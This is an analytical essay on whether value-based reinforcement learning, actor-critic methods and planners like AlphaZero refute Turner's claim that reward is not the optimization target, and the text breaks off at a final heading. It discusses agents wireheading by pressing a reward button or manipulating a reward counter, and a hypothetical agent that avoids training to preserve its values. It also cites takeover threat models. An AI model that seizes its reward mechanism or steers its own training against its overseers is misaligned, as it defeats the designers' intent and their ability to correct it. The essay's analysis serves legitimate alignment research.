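# Does value-based reinforcement learning refute "Reward is not the optimization target"?

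## Turner's claim and the two ways of learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from reward, a number that the training process assigns to what the program has just done. In the LessWrong post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward shapes what the trained program computes, but that this does not make reward the program's goal. Critics replied that his account fits one family of methods but not another, in which the program learns to predict reward and acts on the prediction. For example, Charlie Steiner commented under the post that the same reward signal could train a reward-prediction model inside an agent that then "acts a lot more like a maximizer". The answer matters in practice to AI safety researchers because a capable system that aims at reward might take over the mechanism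 that assigns reward and neglect its task, a failure they call wireheading.

### States, actions and returns

The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, θ. Lecture slides from UT Austin give two examples. In a grid world, the state is the agent's cell and the actions are moves in the four directions. Every step gives a reward of −1, so a shorter path to the goal earns a higher total reward. In a board game, the agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

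In the board game, a good opening move and a blunder both earn a reward of 0, so immediate reward alone is not enough to learn from. The moves differ in their return, which is the sum of rewards from that moment on. Most algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Designers build reinforcement learning algorithms to raise expected return, but the algorithms differ in what they store and what they change as they learn. Most of the dispute over Turner's post comes from that difference.

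### Two learning rules

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, follows the loop that Wu (2023) sets out in an MIT lecture: let the current policy act for an episode, add up the rewards, and use the record to estimate which change in θ would raise expected return. For each action in the episode the update is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here R is the return, α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took. A larger positive return moves the parameters further in that direction, a return of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative return moves them the opposite way. On average over many episodes, these updates follow the gradient of expected return, a theorem Wu credits to Williams in 1992 and to Sutton and colleagues in 2000. The method is "model-free"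 because it differentiates only the policy and so needs no model of how the environment responds.

In the board game example, if the agent wins, the return is 1, and every move it made in that game, good or bad, becomes somewhat more likely in the position where it made it. If it loses, the return is 0 and nothing changes. Good moves become more likely than bad ones only because they occur more often in won games.

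Q-learning, also model-free, stores something else. It keeps a value estimate Q(s,a), a prediction of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted next estimate. Slides from an MIT course explain why the rule closes only a fraction α of the gap: the one reward and the one next state that the agent happened to see may be unrepresentative. To act, the agent compares its estimates and takes the action with the highest Q, apart from some random moves during training that let it discover alternatives.

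Suppose all estimates start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent makes a winning move, so the temporal-difference error is 1 and the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. In a later game, the agent makes a move that leads to the position from which it won. The reward is 0, but the best estimate in that position is now 0.5, so the error is 0.45 and the estimate for the earlier move rises to 0.225. Over repeated games, the win raises the estimates of earlier moves one step at a time.

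In REINFORCE, reward scales each parameter update and sets its sign, and the rule doesn't give the policy network an output that represents expected reward. A Q-network, by contrast, outputs predictions of return, and the agent chooses actions by comparing them. The objection from Q-learning is based on this difference.

Actor-critic methods combine policy gradients with value estimates. The actor is a policy that selects actions, and the critic is a value estimate V(s) that predicts the return from state s. After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error r + γV(s′) − V(s), adjusts the critic's estimate to reduce this error, and uses the error in place of R in the actor's update. If the critic rates a position at 0.6 and the actor's move leads to one rated at 0.9, then with γ = 1 the error is 0.3 and the move becomes more likely, even though no reward has arrived yet.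 PPO (proximal policy optimization), widely used to train language models, is a policy gradient method that ordinarily trains a critic in this way.

### What Turner claimed

In 2022, Turner was arguing against people who expected very capable trained agents to pursue reward more or less by definition. He quoted the field's standard textbook, which describes learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and admitted that he had believed the same through a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes two claims against this view. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The second is that reward is not best understood as a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. Turner holds that reward instead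 changes the network, chiseling "cognitive grooves" into the agent. On this view, a designer who rewards a robot for picking up trash is setting up a reinforcement schedule that strengthens whatever trash-recognizing and trash-seeking routines the robot's network comes to contain, rather than telling the robot how good a clean room is.

In his claim about motivation, Turner denied only that reward would be the main thing a trained agent cares about. He expected generally intelligent agents to have some secondary, weaker values around reward, and he granted that some people care about their own reward for its own sake.

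To make his denial testable, Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In his example, it would choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. When reward always comes with the completed task, a high score doesn't show which of the two an agent would choose. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward, and an agent that predicts reward might not meet it.

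Turner supports the claim about motivation with an example in which a human trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network. While the robot works, its computations are about trash, cans and arms, so the updates strengthen those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to model the button and considers pressing it. Turner asks why it would press it. The robot can foresee that a press would reinforce pressing, but training has never strengthened any computation that picks actions because they lead to updates. In this passage Turner calls reward "cognition-updater" to avoid the suggestion of pleasure in the word "reward".

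Turner did describe how an agent could come to seek reward. If someone eats pizza while already thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward reinforces that thought too, and the person becomes slightly more of a reward-seeker. Turner considered this one of many ways an agent could develop, and saw no reason to expect it early in training. He wrote that an agent could equally well think that putting trash away leads to a blue wall, and that nobody predicts agents obsessed with blue walls.

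The 2022 text also discusses one value-based method, value iteration. It keeps a table of value estimates for states and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours, until the agent can act well by moving to the state with the highest estimate. Turner conceded that theorems guarantee convergence to a policy that is optimal for the reward function. If drugs on the far side of the world carry an enormous reward, for example, the estimates will eventually lead the agent there. He answered that the guarantee depends on the agent trying everything, and that a real agent which tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. His answer is about exploration and doesn't address the structure of the learning rule, which the critics' case is based on.

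### The argument from selection

Turner argued that selection for a quantity does not in general produce agents that pursue it. This was his first reply to a natural objection to the button story, that training selects for high reward and so an agent that wants reward should do best. His example was evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind, and produced humans who mostly do not care about that number.

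More specifically, he answers that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours reward-seekers, goal-seekers and red-seekers. He added that an agent which already cares about clean rooms has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change its values and leave the rooms dirty.

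The weak point in this argument is the phrase "always accompanies". In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that incomplete exploration would not plausibly teach an agent to care about the task instead of the reward unless the two were perfectly aligned in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes replied that regularization, the pressure in training towards simpler or smaller solutions, can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. His reply leaves Turner's conclusion possible, but makes it depend on how often, and how visibly, reward and task diverge in a particular training run, rather than on a general argument. Turner's evolution example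 still supports the more modest point he used it for, that selection alone does not settle the question.

### How far the claim reaches

Whether Q-learning counts against Turner depends partly on whether he meant to cover it. In the original post, he discussed whether the choice of algorithm matters for each of his two claims. For the claim about motivation, he wrote that it "might matter". He had begun with model-free methods that train an actor and had since considered a few setups in which the agent plans with a model of its environment. He thought the key lessons held in general, though the setup would affect which values grow, and he allowed that some algorithm might exist which does train reward optimizers. For the claim about the nature of reward, he wrote that the choice should be irrelevant as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. Q-learning does this, so the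 broader claim covers it.

On 15 November 2022 Turner edited the post. He had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, and he now said that this is not true in general, even of policy gradients. One of the sentences he replaced, preserved in a comment of his, had said that agents which do not think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers", because there would be no reward-oriented computations for the updates to reinforce. His replacement no longer rules this out. It describes being motivated by reward as one possible direction of development, and adds that the most direct path to it seems to start from decisions that reward already motivates. Byrnes, who broadly agreed with the post, had complained that the old wording read like a confident claim about every possible reinforcement learning agent.

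Then, on 18 September 2023, he added a note near the top that limits the post to "the model-free policy gradient setting" and gives PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Turner rejected the reading that this note withdraws his claim about the methods critics were raising, such as Q-learning, which is model-free but not a policy gradient method. When a critic cited the limitation against him, he replied that the post had analysed only the model-free case but that its lesson was wider, except for systems that get most of their power from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. He therefore holds his conclusion more widely than the policy gradient setting he argued it for, and applying it to value-based methods requires a separate argument.

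### Two things with a target

Some of the disagreement came from the title. In the same comment thread, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, said he disliked it because it implies that there is a single optimization target. He distinguished the target of the reinforcement learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, and avoided speaking of the target of "the agent", which could mean either. REINFORCE, for example, updates the network along the gradient of expected return, so the algorithm increases return, but the formula does not determine what the resulting network itself optimizes for. Turner drew the same distinction when a reader suggested that a model which training drives up the reward function does "optimize for reward" in that sense. He replied that training optimizes the model in the direction of past rewards, and that the model may reach very high reward without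 itself optimizing for it.

Ngo also used the evolution example against Turner. He wrote that humans not aiming at genetic fitness is an important insight, but is no reason to accuse biologists of error when they say that evolution optimizes for fitness. Turner had made a similar accusation against *Reward is Enough*, a paper whose thesis is that maximizing reward is enough to drive intelligent behaviour. Ngo pointed out that this thesis could be true whatever the trained policy aims at. Turner reread the paper, found that he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally retracted his comment.

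Some disagreement remains even with this distinction. In a later retrospective, Turner described challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a workshop talk in which Bengio presented reinforcement learning as training reward maximizers. A reader wondered whether Bengio had meant the training process while Turner meant the trained policy. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had also meant trained policies, and that Bengio had predicted they would by default maximize reward even in situations unlike their training.

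## What the learning rules show about value estimates

Turner limited his post to methods like PPO and REINFORCE. A reader then asked in the comments whether reward is the optimization target for Q-learning, which acts on predicted returns, even if it isn't for policy gradients. Turner appears not to have replied, and his closest statements are in other threads under *Reward is not the optimization target*. When Paul Christiano said deep reinforcement learning uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward, Turner answered that this fits plain policy gradients "but not DQN", the standard neural-network version of Q-learning. When Charlie Steiner suggested that reward could instead train a reward-prediction model inside the agent, Turner wrote "The arguments apply in this case as well", without saying how.

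Turner's remark about DQN is correct, but it doesn't help him much. REINFORCE optimizes return more directly, by following the gradient of expected return. DQN learns to make predictions by reducing temporal-difference errors, and its behaviour improves only because the agent acts on those predictions. But the Q-network, unlike the policy network, computes an estimate of return when it acts. Q-learning is therefore the harder case for Turner, because his claim about motivation concerns the trained network.

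### The objection from Bellman's equation

The mathematical version of the objection appeals to Bellman's equation, which the Q-learning update pushes the estimates towards:

Q\*(s,a) = E[r + γ · max Q\*(s′,a′)]

Here Q\*(s,a) is the best expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the rewards and next states that may follow. The equation splits that return into the next reward and the discounted best return from the next state. If an agent's estimates satisfy the equation for every state and action, the agent can maximize its expected return by comparing these predictions of future reward and always taking the action with the highest one.

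The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described reinforcement learning in much this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his account, the learner keeps the same final goal, maximizing future reward, while it builds an evaluation function whose values estimate more and more accurately how useful each state or action is for getting reward.

In 2024, a commenter quoted Bostrom's passage under a post in which Turner had criticised Bostrom. A defender of Turner had pointed out that many algorithms share REINFORCE's form, in which some quantity scales the gradient much as a learning rate does. The quantity can be the return, a Q estimate, a temporal-difference error or an advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The commenter agreed but replied that Q estimates and advantages are not reward. They estimate an action's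 effect on the sum of future rewards, and researchers use them to raise that sum more consistently than plain REINFORCE does.

This is right about why the algorithms exist, but the designers' purpose doesn't settle what the resulting network aims at. Another commenter in the same discussion made a narrower claim about the network itself, writing that methods such as DQN produce policies with an internal component that looks for actions maximizing "some learned objective". That fairly describes a Q-learner, but it leaves open whether the learned objective is reward.

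### A button that pays ten

One objector pointed out that the field's standard textbook opens with bandits, and doubted that anyone would deny that reward is the target there. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions with unknown rewards. Turner's trash robot faces such a problem if, in each round, it either bins some trash for a reward of 1 or presses a button for a reward of 10. The round then ends, so the update doesn't depend on a next state. With a step size of 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, Q-learning might go as follows.

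| Round | Action | Reward | Q(trash) afterwards | Q(button) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bin trash | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Bin trash | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Bin trash | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Press button (random move) | 10 | 0.875 | 5 |

Until round 4, the agent's greedy choice, the action with the highest estimate, is trash. A single press makes the button the greedy choice, and later presses raise the button's estimate to 7.5, then 8.75, and on towards 10.

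Suppose a REINFORCE agent presses the button 5% of the time. Its policy has one adjustable number per action and converts the two numbers into probabilities with a softmax. With a step size of 0.1, a press that gives a reward of 10 raises the button's number by 0.95 and lowers the number for binning trash by the same amount. This raises the probability of pressing to about 26%. A second press would raise it to about 61%, while binning trash between the two presses would lower it by only about one percentage point.

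The step sizes are illustrative, and with different ones REINFORCE could react faster than Q-learning. With a step size of 0.05, a Q-learning agent that had already binned trash twenty times would have a Q(trash) of about 0.64. The first press would raise Q(button) only to 0.5, so the agent would still prefer trash. With a step size of 1, REINFORCE would raise the probability of pressing the button from 5% to nearly 100% after one press.

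Whatever the step size, the two agents store different things. The Q-learner ends up with estimates near 1 and 10, on the same scale as the rewards, and ranks the actions by them. The REINFORCE agent stores only tendencies to act, and any positive reward strengthens the tendency to repeat the action before it. In Q-learning, a positive reward can weaken an action. If the action's estimate is 5 and the reward is 1, the error is −4 and the estimate falls.

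This counts against Turner's broader claim that reward is not best understood as a utility function. Q-learning's updates are local, as that claim requires, but they copy the relative sizes of the rewards into the values the Q-learner uses to choose actions. Once it has tried both actions many times, treating the rewards as a ranking of outcomes predicts its behaviour very well.

Turner's point about exploration holds in the example, but only barely. Before the first press, Q(button) is zero because the agent has no experience of it, and a purely greedy agent would bin trash forever. But if random moves press the button in 5% of rounds, the chance of going a hundred rounds without a press is about 0.6%. A button on the other side of a large building might stay untouched for much longer. For an AI that might press the button early in training, Turner advised keeping the button out of reach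 until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. The advice is sensible, and in giving it Turner accepts that a press during exploration would teach the agent to press again.

Steiner proposed a test of how much exploration matters. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a grid world. Later, an automated system elsewhere in the grid sets a pattern of buttons that determines the reward. The pattern correctly shows whether the agent succeeded 99% of the time and is random otherwise. Steiner expected an agent trained by plain gradient descent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone if flipping buttons at random usually led to very bad reward. If random flips were fairly harmless, he expected a sizeable fraction of these agents to start manipulating the buttons. He expected much more manipulation from Agent57, a DeepMind system for Atari games that acts on value estimates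 and earns extra reward for exploring.

Turner said these sounded like predictions he might make, since his argument was about agents that don't reach the button early. They still disagreed about what the behaviour would mean. Steiner thought the changes that help an agent solve games with rare rewards also make it act as if reward motivates it. Turner, who had not looked into Agent57, expected it would not really optimize reward in the cases his post was about.

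### Predicting reward without aiming at it

Turner's most relevant argument against the objection came in a different exchange. Wei Dai had described an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number and considers trying to increase it. Training would then favour versions of the agent that decide to try. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the post, objected that the algorithm can't reinforce a decision the agent never makes. Matthew "Vaniver" Gray countered that if some parameter controls how hard the agent pursues reward, the gradient should increase it. An agent that sees its reward, he added, will have some weights connecting that input to the rest of the network.

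Turner replied that this might give the network a circuit that predicts reward, but he didn't see why the circuit would motivate the agent. He wrote that he could roughly predict the reward signals in his own brain, and "that doesn't make me a reward optimizer".

This is a reasonable answer to Gray. A policy network may contain a prediction of reward that affects its actions strongly, weakly or not at all, and nothing in the policy gradient rule connects the prediction to the choice of action. In Q-learning, the designer makes that connection. The agent predicts the return for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, so the predictions determine every action except random ones. Turner's comparison with his own brain would fit a Q-learner only if his predictions of his own reward determined all his actions.

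Defending Turner's conclusion for Q-learning therefore requires a further claim, that the network's predicted return may track something other than reward. A related LessWrong post tentatively suggests something similar, that Q-learning and planning systems work with the outputs of a value network, which training makes correlate with reward but which are not reward itself. That is true, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent isn't aiming at reward. An investor has to act on estimates of profit and still aims at profit. The difference between estimate and reward matters only if the two diverge in situations the agent meets, and the agent then follows the estimate.

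### When the estimate tracks something else

They can come apart when training never separates reward from something that accompanies it. Suppose that a Q-learner scores an action by two features of its outcome: whether trash ends up in the bin, and whether the counter that records reward goes up. In training the two always happen together, and the reward is 1. The agent's estimate is linear:

Q = w₁ · trash + w₂ · counter

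The trash feature is 2 when trash is in the bin, and the counter feature is 1 when the counter rises, perhaps because of how the robot's sensors encode the two events. Both weights start at zero. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂. Learning stops when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2.

The trained agent now faces the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer, between the task without the reward and the reward without the task. It scores trash alone at 0.8 and the counter alone at 0.2, so it takes the trash and forgoes the reward. If the scales are instead 1 for trash and 2 for the counter, the scores reverse and the agent takes the reward. Both agents have the same learning rule and rewards, and both predict reward perfectly throughout training. They choose differently because their networks represent trash and the counter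 at different scales.

Later in the exchange with Gray, Turner appealed to this kind of effect, which machine learning researchers call gradient starvation. Once one feature accounts for the outcome, little error remains to train the others. Turner gave the example of an agent that already grabs and licks any lollipop in front of it, so thinking about reward would add nothing for training to strengthen. Gray accepted this as a real reason but called it "substantially more contingent" than Turner's general argument. The two-feature agent also supports Gray's assessment, because the same mechanism produces a reward optimizer when the counter is the stronger feature.

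The example also assumes that trash and reward always occur together in training. Steiner asked Turner what would happen if reward went with the goal only 99.5% of the time but always went with the button. Turner thought his arguments would still hold, though training might be slower. They don't hold for the two-feature agent. Suppose that in one round out of 200 the trash goes into the bin, the counter doesn't move and the reward is 0. With a step size of 0.1, each such exception, followed by enough ordinary rounds to restore the fit, leaves w₁ 8% smaller and w₂ correspondingly larger. After six exceptions, or about 1,200 rounds, the agent scores the counter alone at about 0.52 and trash alone at about 0.48. With more exceptions, the weight on trash shrinks towards zero.

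Turner's answer would hold for a network with no feature for the counter, because the network could not distinguish the exceptions from other cases and its estimate for binning trash would settle near 0.995. Real networks are not linear and have many features, so the figure of six exceptions does not apply to them. But the example shows that a value estimate can come to reflect a rare difference between task and reward if the network represents that difference, and that "slower" is then the wrong description.

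It also matters whether the agent keeps learning once binning trash no longer brings reward. The two-feature agent scores trash alone at 0.8 and the counter alone at 0.2. If it keeps learning with a step size of 0.1 while choosing between them, it first bins the trash and gets nothing, so the estimate for trash drops to 0.48. After two more tries the estimate is 0.17, and the agent switches to the counter without any random exploration. A greedy agent that is still learning corrects estimates that are too high, because it keeps acting on them, but it can leave estimates that are too low, like the one for the untried button, uncorrected indefinitely. If learning stops while trash still has the higher estimate, the agent will keep choosing trash over reward. Bostrom's description therefore fits a Q-learner that is still updating better than it fits a frozen network.

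The appeal to Bellman's equation has a similar limit. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines how well the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the equation, measures the accuracy of a value estimate. If the equation holds for every state and action, the estimate must be the true one, but with limited data, infinitely many wrong estimates can satisfy it exactly on that data. For example, a robot with Q(trash) = 1 and Q(button) = 0 that has never pressed the button has zero error on every round in its experience, even if Q(button) is wrong. In longer tasks, a wrong estimate for an untried action can also make the estimates for earlier steps wrong. If an unrewarded step leads to a state whose next action is missing from the data, then with γ = 0.9 the equation holds for that step if both actions are valued at 0, but also if the step is valued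 at 9 and the next action at 10.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found that errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If every estimate is too high by 10 and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.1. An equal error in every estimate wouldn't change which action scores highest, but unequal errors can. Gaps in the data cause the same problem for Q-learning, although it estimates the value of the best policy and the paper is about estimating the value of a given one.

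This weakens the claim that a Q-learner's choices must maximize reward, because the claim depends on accurate value estimates for actions the agent may never have tried. It gives less support to Turner's picture of agents that come to value the task, since a mistaken estimate could lead the agent to bin trash but could equally lead it to press the button or do something useless.

### Critics that train and critics that act

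Actor-critic methods also learn to predict return, but whether the objection applies to them depends on how they use the prediction. Course slides from MIT list PPO under policy optimization and DQN under Q-learning, although both ordinarily train a value estimate. PPO uses its critic only to help compute updates, so a developer can delete the critic after training without changing the actor's behavior, whereas a Q-learner needs its Q-network to choose actions. Turner's post covers PPO, so training a value estimate isn't enough to put a method outside his argument.

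Suppose the REINFORCE agent in the button example gains a critic, which has learned to expect a return of 1 from binning trash. The first press now produces an error of 9 instead of 10, and the probability of pressing rises from 5% to about 23%. Binning trash produces an error of 0 and leaves the actor unchanged. As presses become common, the critic's prediction rises. By the time it reaches 5, binning trash produces an error of −4 and becomes less likely, even though its reward is still 1. The commenter who defended Bostrom was right that such estimates raise total reward more consistently. But the update compares the actions, and the actor receives only the resulting change to its parameters. The actor may learn to press the button without containing any prediction of the reward for pressing it.

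In practice, many implementations let the actor and critic share most of their layers, so the gradients that train the critic to predict return also shape the features the actor uses. A commenter on the related LessWrong post concluded that the actor then gets practically all the information it needs about reward. Turner's reply to Gray applies here. Shared layers may well give the actor access to a prediction of reward, but unlike in Q-learning, the architecture doesn't make the actor choose actions based on that prediction. Finding out whether a particular actor does so takes experiments on the trained network.

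DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), also on the MIT slides, falls between PPO and Q-learning. It trains a critic to estimate Q(s,a), then adjusts the actor's action in the direction that raises this estimate. The finished actor runs without the critic, but training has fitted it to the critic's estimates. It will tend to go for the counter or the trash, depending on which had the higher estimated value.

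## Whether planning turns a value estimate into pursuit of reward

A Q-learner compares one stored value estimate per action. A planning agent also uses a model of its environment to predict where each action leads. Critics of Turner think planning makes an agent pursue reward itself rather than a high estimate, because an agent that looks far enough ahead can predict the reward.

### What the convergence theorems require

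Value iteration, the value-based method Turner discussed, is itself a form of planning. It starts with full knowledge of how the environment responds to every action and what reward follows, and it repeats one update for every state:

V(s) ← max E[r + γ · V(s′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions open in s. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps remove 99% of the error. The agent doesn't have to take a single action while this happens.

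Q-learning has no such knowledge and must gather it by acting. Its convergence theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, in an environment whose rules stay the same. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step size to shrink slowly enough that the estimates can reach the correct values from any starting point, but fast enough that random variation averages out. A neural network doesn't have separate entries, because changing one of its estimates changes others too.

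Turner's point that a real agent can't safely try everything is a good answer to the Q-learning theorem. But value iteration, his own example, sends the agent after the distant drugs because the model includes their reward, whether or not the agent has ever tried them. A real agent's limitation in that case is that its model is incomplete. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, made a similar point in the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*, another forum post. He wrote that planning can optimize without the agent first experiencing every state, and that researchers treat learning from other information, such as a sign, as evidence that an animal or algorithm uses a model. For example, an agent that can read the label on a reward button doesn't need to press it to learn what it does. Limited exploration therefore gives less protection against pursuit of reward as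 models improve, which is a problem for Turner's argument because his claim was about very capable agents.

### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner's second reason for thinking capable agents would leave the button alone came out in an exchange with Paul Christiano under *Reward is not the optimization target*. Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* similarly put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a powerful model not to do whatever earns the most reward in training. They argue that anyone who expects this is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient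 descent consistently falls short, and should show it by predicting the failures.

Christiano's argument works only if reward and the task diverge during training and gradient descent can reach the reward-seeking policy from the network's current parameters. Even then, it doesn't establish which motive the agent has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that an agent seeking the return on a single action typically behaves just like one seeking reward over the whole episode. Either motive would count against Turner's claim.

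Turner replied that a deep Q-network learns only from experiences it has had, and that its own choices affect which experiences it has. He imagined a smart, reflective agent trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry it gets. A new task offers a reward of 100 for eating a blueberry at the end of a maze. The agent foresees that if it ate the blueberry, training would make it seek blueberries, and it would collect fewer raspberries. So it stays out of the maze, never gets trained on the blueberry reward, and keeps its preference for raspberries.

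Jacob Cannell, another commenter, called this a "bizarre combination" of abilities. He argued that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it must also be able to predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would then pursue it. He bet that EfficientZero, a planning system that learns its own model of the environment, would take the blueberry. Someone else defended Turner, saying that the agent may predict well and still be steered by a learned value function, which by default won't match the reward. Cannell replied that EfficientZero also has a learned value function. He compared each better plan its search finds to the blueberry, and said the system wouldn't work at all if it avoided such plans.

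Who is right depends on how the agent scores a plan. EfficientZero adds the rewards its model predicts over n steps to a value estimate for the state where the plan stops:

score = r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · rₙ + γⁿ · V(sₙ)

If the model predicts the reward of 100 and γ is close to 1, the blueberry plan scores higher unless its value estimate for what follows is about 99 lower than the raspberry plan's. A different planner might score plans by V(sₙ) alone. If its value function has learned only from raspberries, it could value the blueberry at 0 even while its model correctly predicts both the reward and the update. So the combination Cannell found bizarre is possible, but EfficientZero doesn't have it. People seem capable of it. In the discussion of *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a commenter described a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding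 than any meditation but declines them because they would redirect his goals.

Cannell's bet also requires the model to predict the reward of 100. EfficientZero learns its model from experience, and if that experience contains no blueberries, the predicted reward might be 0. Cannell offered the bet as a forecast and gave no results from such a run.

Turner's agent needs control over its own exploration. A standard deep Q-network lacks that control because the designer fixes how often it moves at random. In a large maze, this may hardly matter. Suppose the blueberry is ten steps away, each step goes against the agent's greedy choice, and the agent moves in one of four random directions 5% of the time. It then has a 1.25% chance of taking each required step, and a chance below one in 10¹⁹ of taking all ten in a row, so it would almost certainly miss the blueberry without reflecting on anything.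 Designers add curiosity bonuses and planning to help agents find rewards that random moves would miss.

Turner was more modest in later replies, saying that he had described a sufficient condition for an agent to avoid the reward and wasn't sure when it would hold. He wrote to Christiano that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader, so his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents influencing their own training. The blueberry example explains how a taste for raspberries could last once an agent has it, but it assumes that training produced that taste rather than a taste for reward.

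Daniel Filan doubted that it would last. He argued that training in a complicated environment should reinforce trying new things in case they are good, which pushes an agent towards whatever earns the most reward among the situations it can reach. Turner thought the agent would instead learn to try new things unless they would obviously change its values for the worse. That seems plausible for an agent that can foresee such changes, but by the time it can, the habit Filan described may already have led it to the button.

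### Does AlphaZero aim at reward?

The dispute over planning intensified in 2024, when Gwern complained in the comments on Turner's post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that Turner treated planners such as AlphaZero as annoying exceptions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network with tree search. The search explores sequences of moves from the current position, and the network estimates the chance of winning at the end of each sequence. The search then uses these estimates to evaluate the moves available in the current position.

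Turner denied that AlphaZero was an exception. He wrote that training an evaluator on reward and then searching over its estimates doesn't mean the whole system aims at reward. It might aim at something that correlated with reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He did allow an exception for search scored directly on reward, which covered AIXI. AIXI is an idealized agent that plans with every computable model of its environment, and nobody could build it.

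Gwern replied that a large enough search tree reaches the ends of games, where the rules give the true result and the network's mistakes no longer matter. He called the network a cache, a store of approximate answers, so the search doesn't have to compute everything from scratch. He argued that adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.

In a small example of what he had in mind, AlphaZero must choose between move A, which its network estimates at 0.7, and move B, which it estimates at 0.6. In fact, A loses against the best reply, while B wins against every reply. The results below assume that the opponent picks the reply with the lowest score for AlphaZero.

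| How far the search looks | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the position after the move | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |
| To the position after the reply | 0.65 | 0.6 | A |
| To the end of the game | 0 | 1 | B |

AlphaZero's search averages the scores it collects under each move, so the correction is gradual. If 100 simulated lines under A have averaged 0.7, another 17 that end in a loss will lower the average to just below 0.6. The program will then choose B, even if the network is as wrong as before.

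Gwern is right about unlimited search, but AlphaZero's search is always limited. Go has about 16.7 billion possible sequences for the first four moves, while AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move when training against itself. Early in a game, nearly all its scores therefore come from the network, and towards the end more of them come from real results. A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* described AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as direct reward maximization guided by heuristics learned from experience. That description seems fairer to AlphaZero too than either side's summary, with the balance between reward maximization and learned heuristics changing from move to move.

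Training can also correct a bad estimate. AlphaZero adjusts its network towards the results of finished games, so if positions like the one after A keep losing, their estimates fall. Gwern's claim that the system corrects its errors "eventually" relies on both search and training. Once training stops, only the search can compensate for a bad estimate.

The discussion under *When is reward ever the optimization target* contains a clearer case of search on reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several responses and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The commenter who gave this example also counted AlphaZero as a reward optimizer, saying that it mixes predicted reward with the results of random playouts to the end of the game. AlphaGo used those playouts, but AlphaZero dropped them, so its search uses a real result only when the tree reaches a finished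 game.

As evidence, Gwern pointed to Go and chess programs that give up territory or pieces when ahead to secure the win. The search passes back only wins and losses, so the programs ignore the margin. This behavior counts against Turner's suggestion that such a system might aim to capture pieces. But it can't show whether the programs pursue reward or winning, because the two always coincide in these games.

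The reward AlphaZero receives would differ from the scoring rule in its simulator if an operator started rewarding it for losing but left the rule unchanged. A search to the end of the game would still choose winning moves. It considers only legal moves, none of which affects the computer that records reward. By Turner's definition, even a perfect search of this kind wouldn't be a reward optimizer, because it would choose a win that earned no reward. It would pursue the reward function its programmers wrote into the model. This still weakens Turner's other claim, that reward isn't best understood as a utility function, because the search uses the scoring rule as a utility function.

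### When the agent has to learn its model

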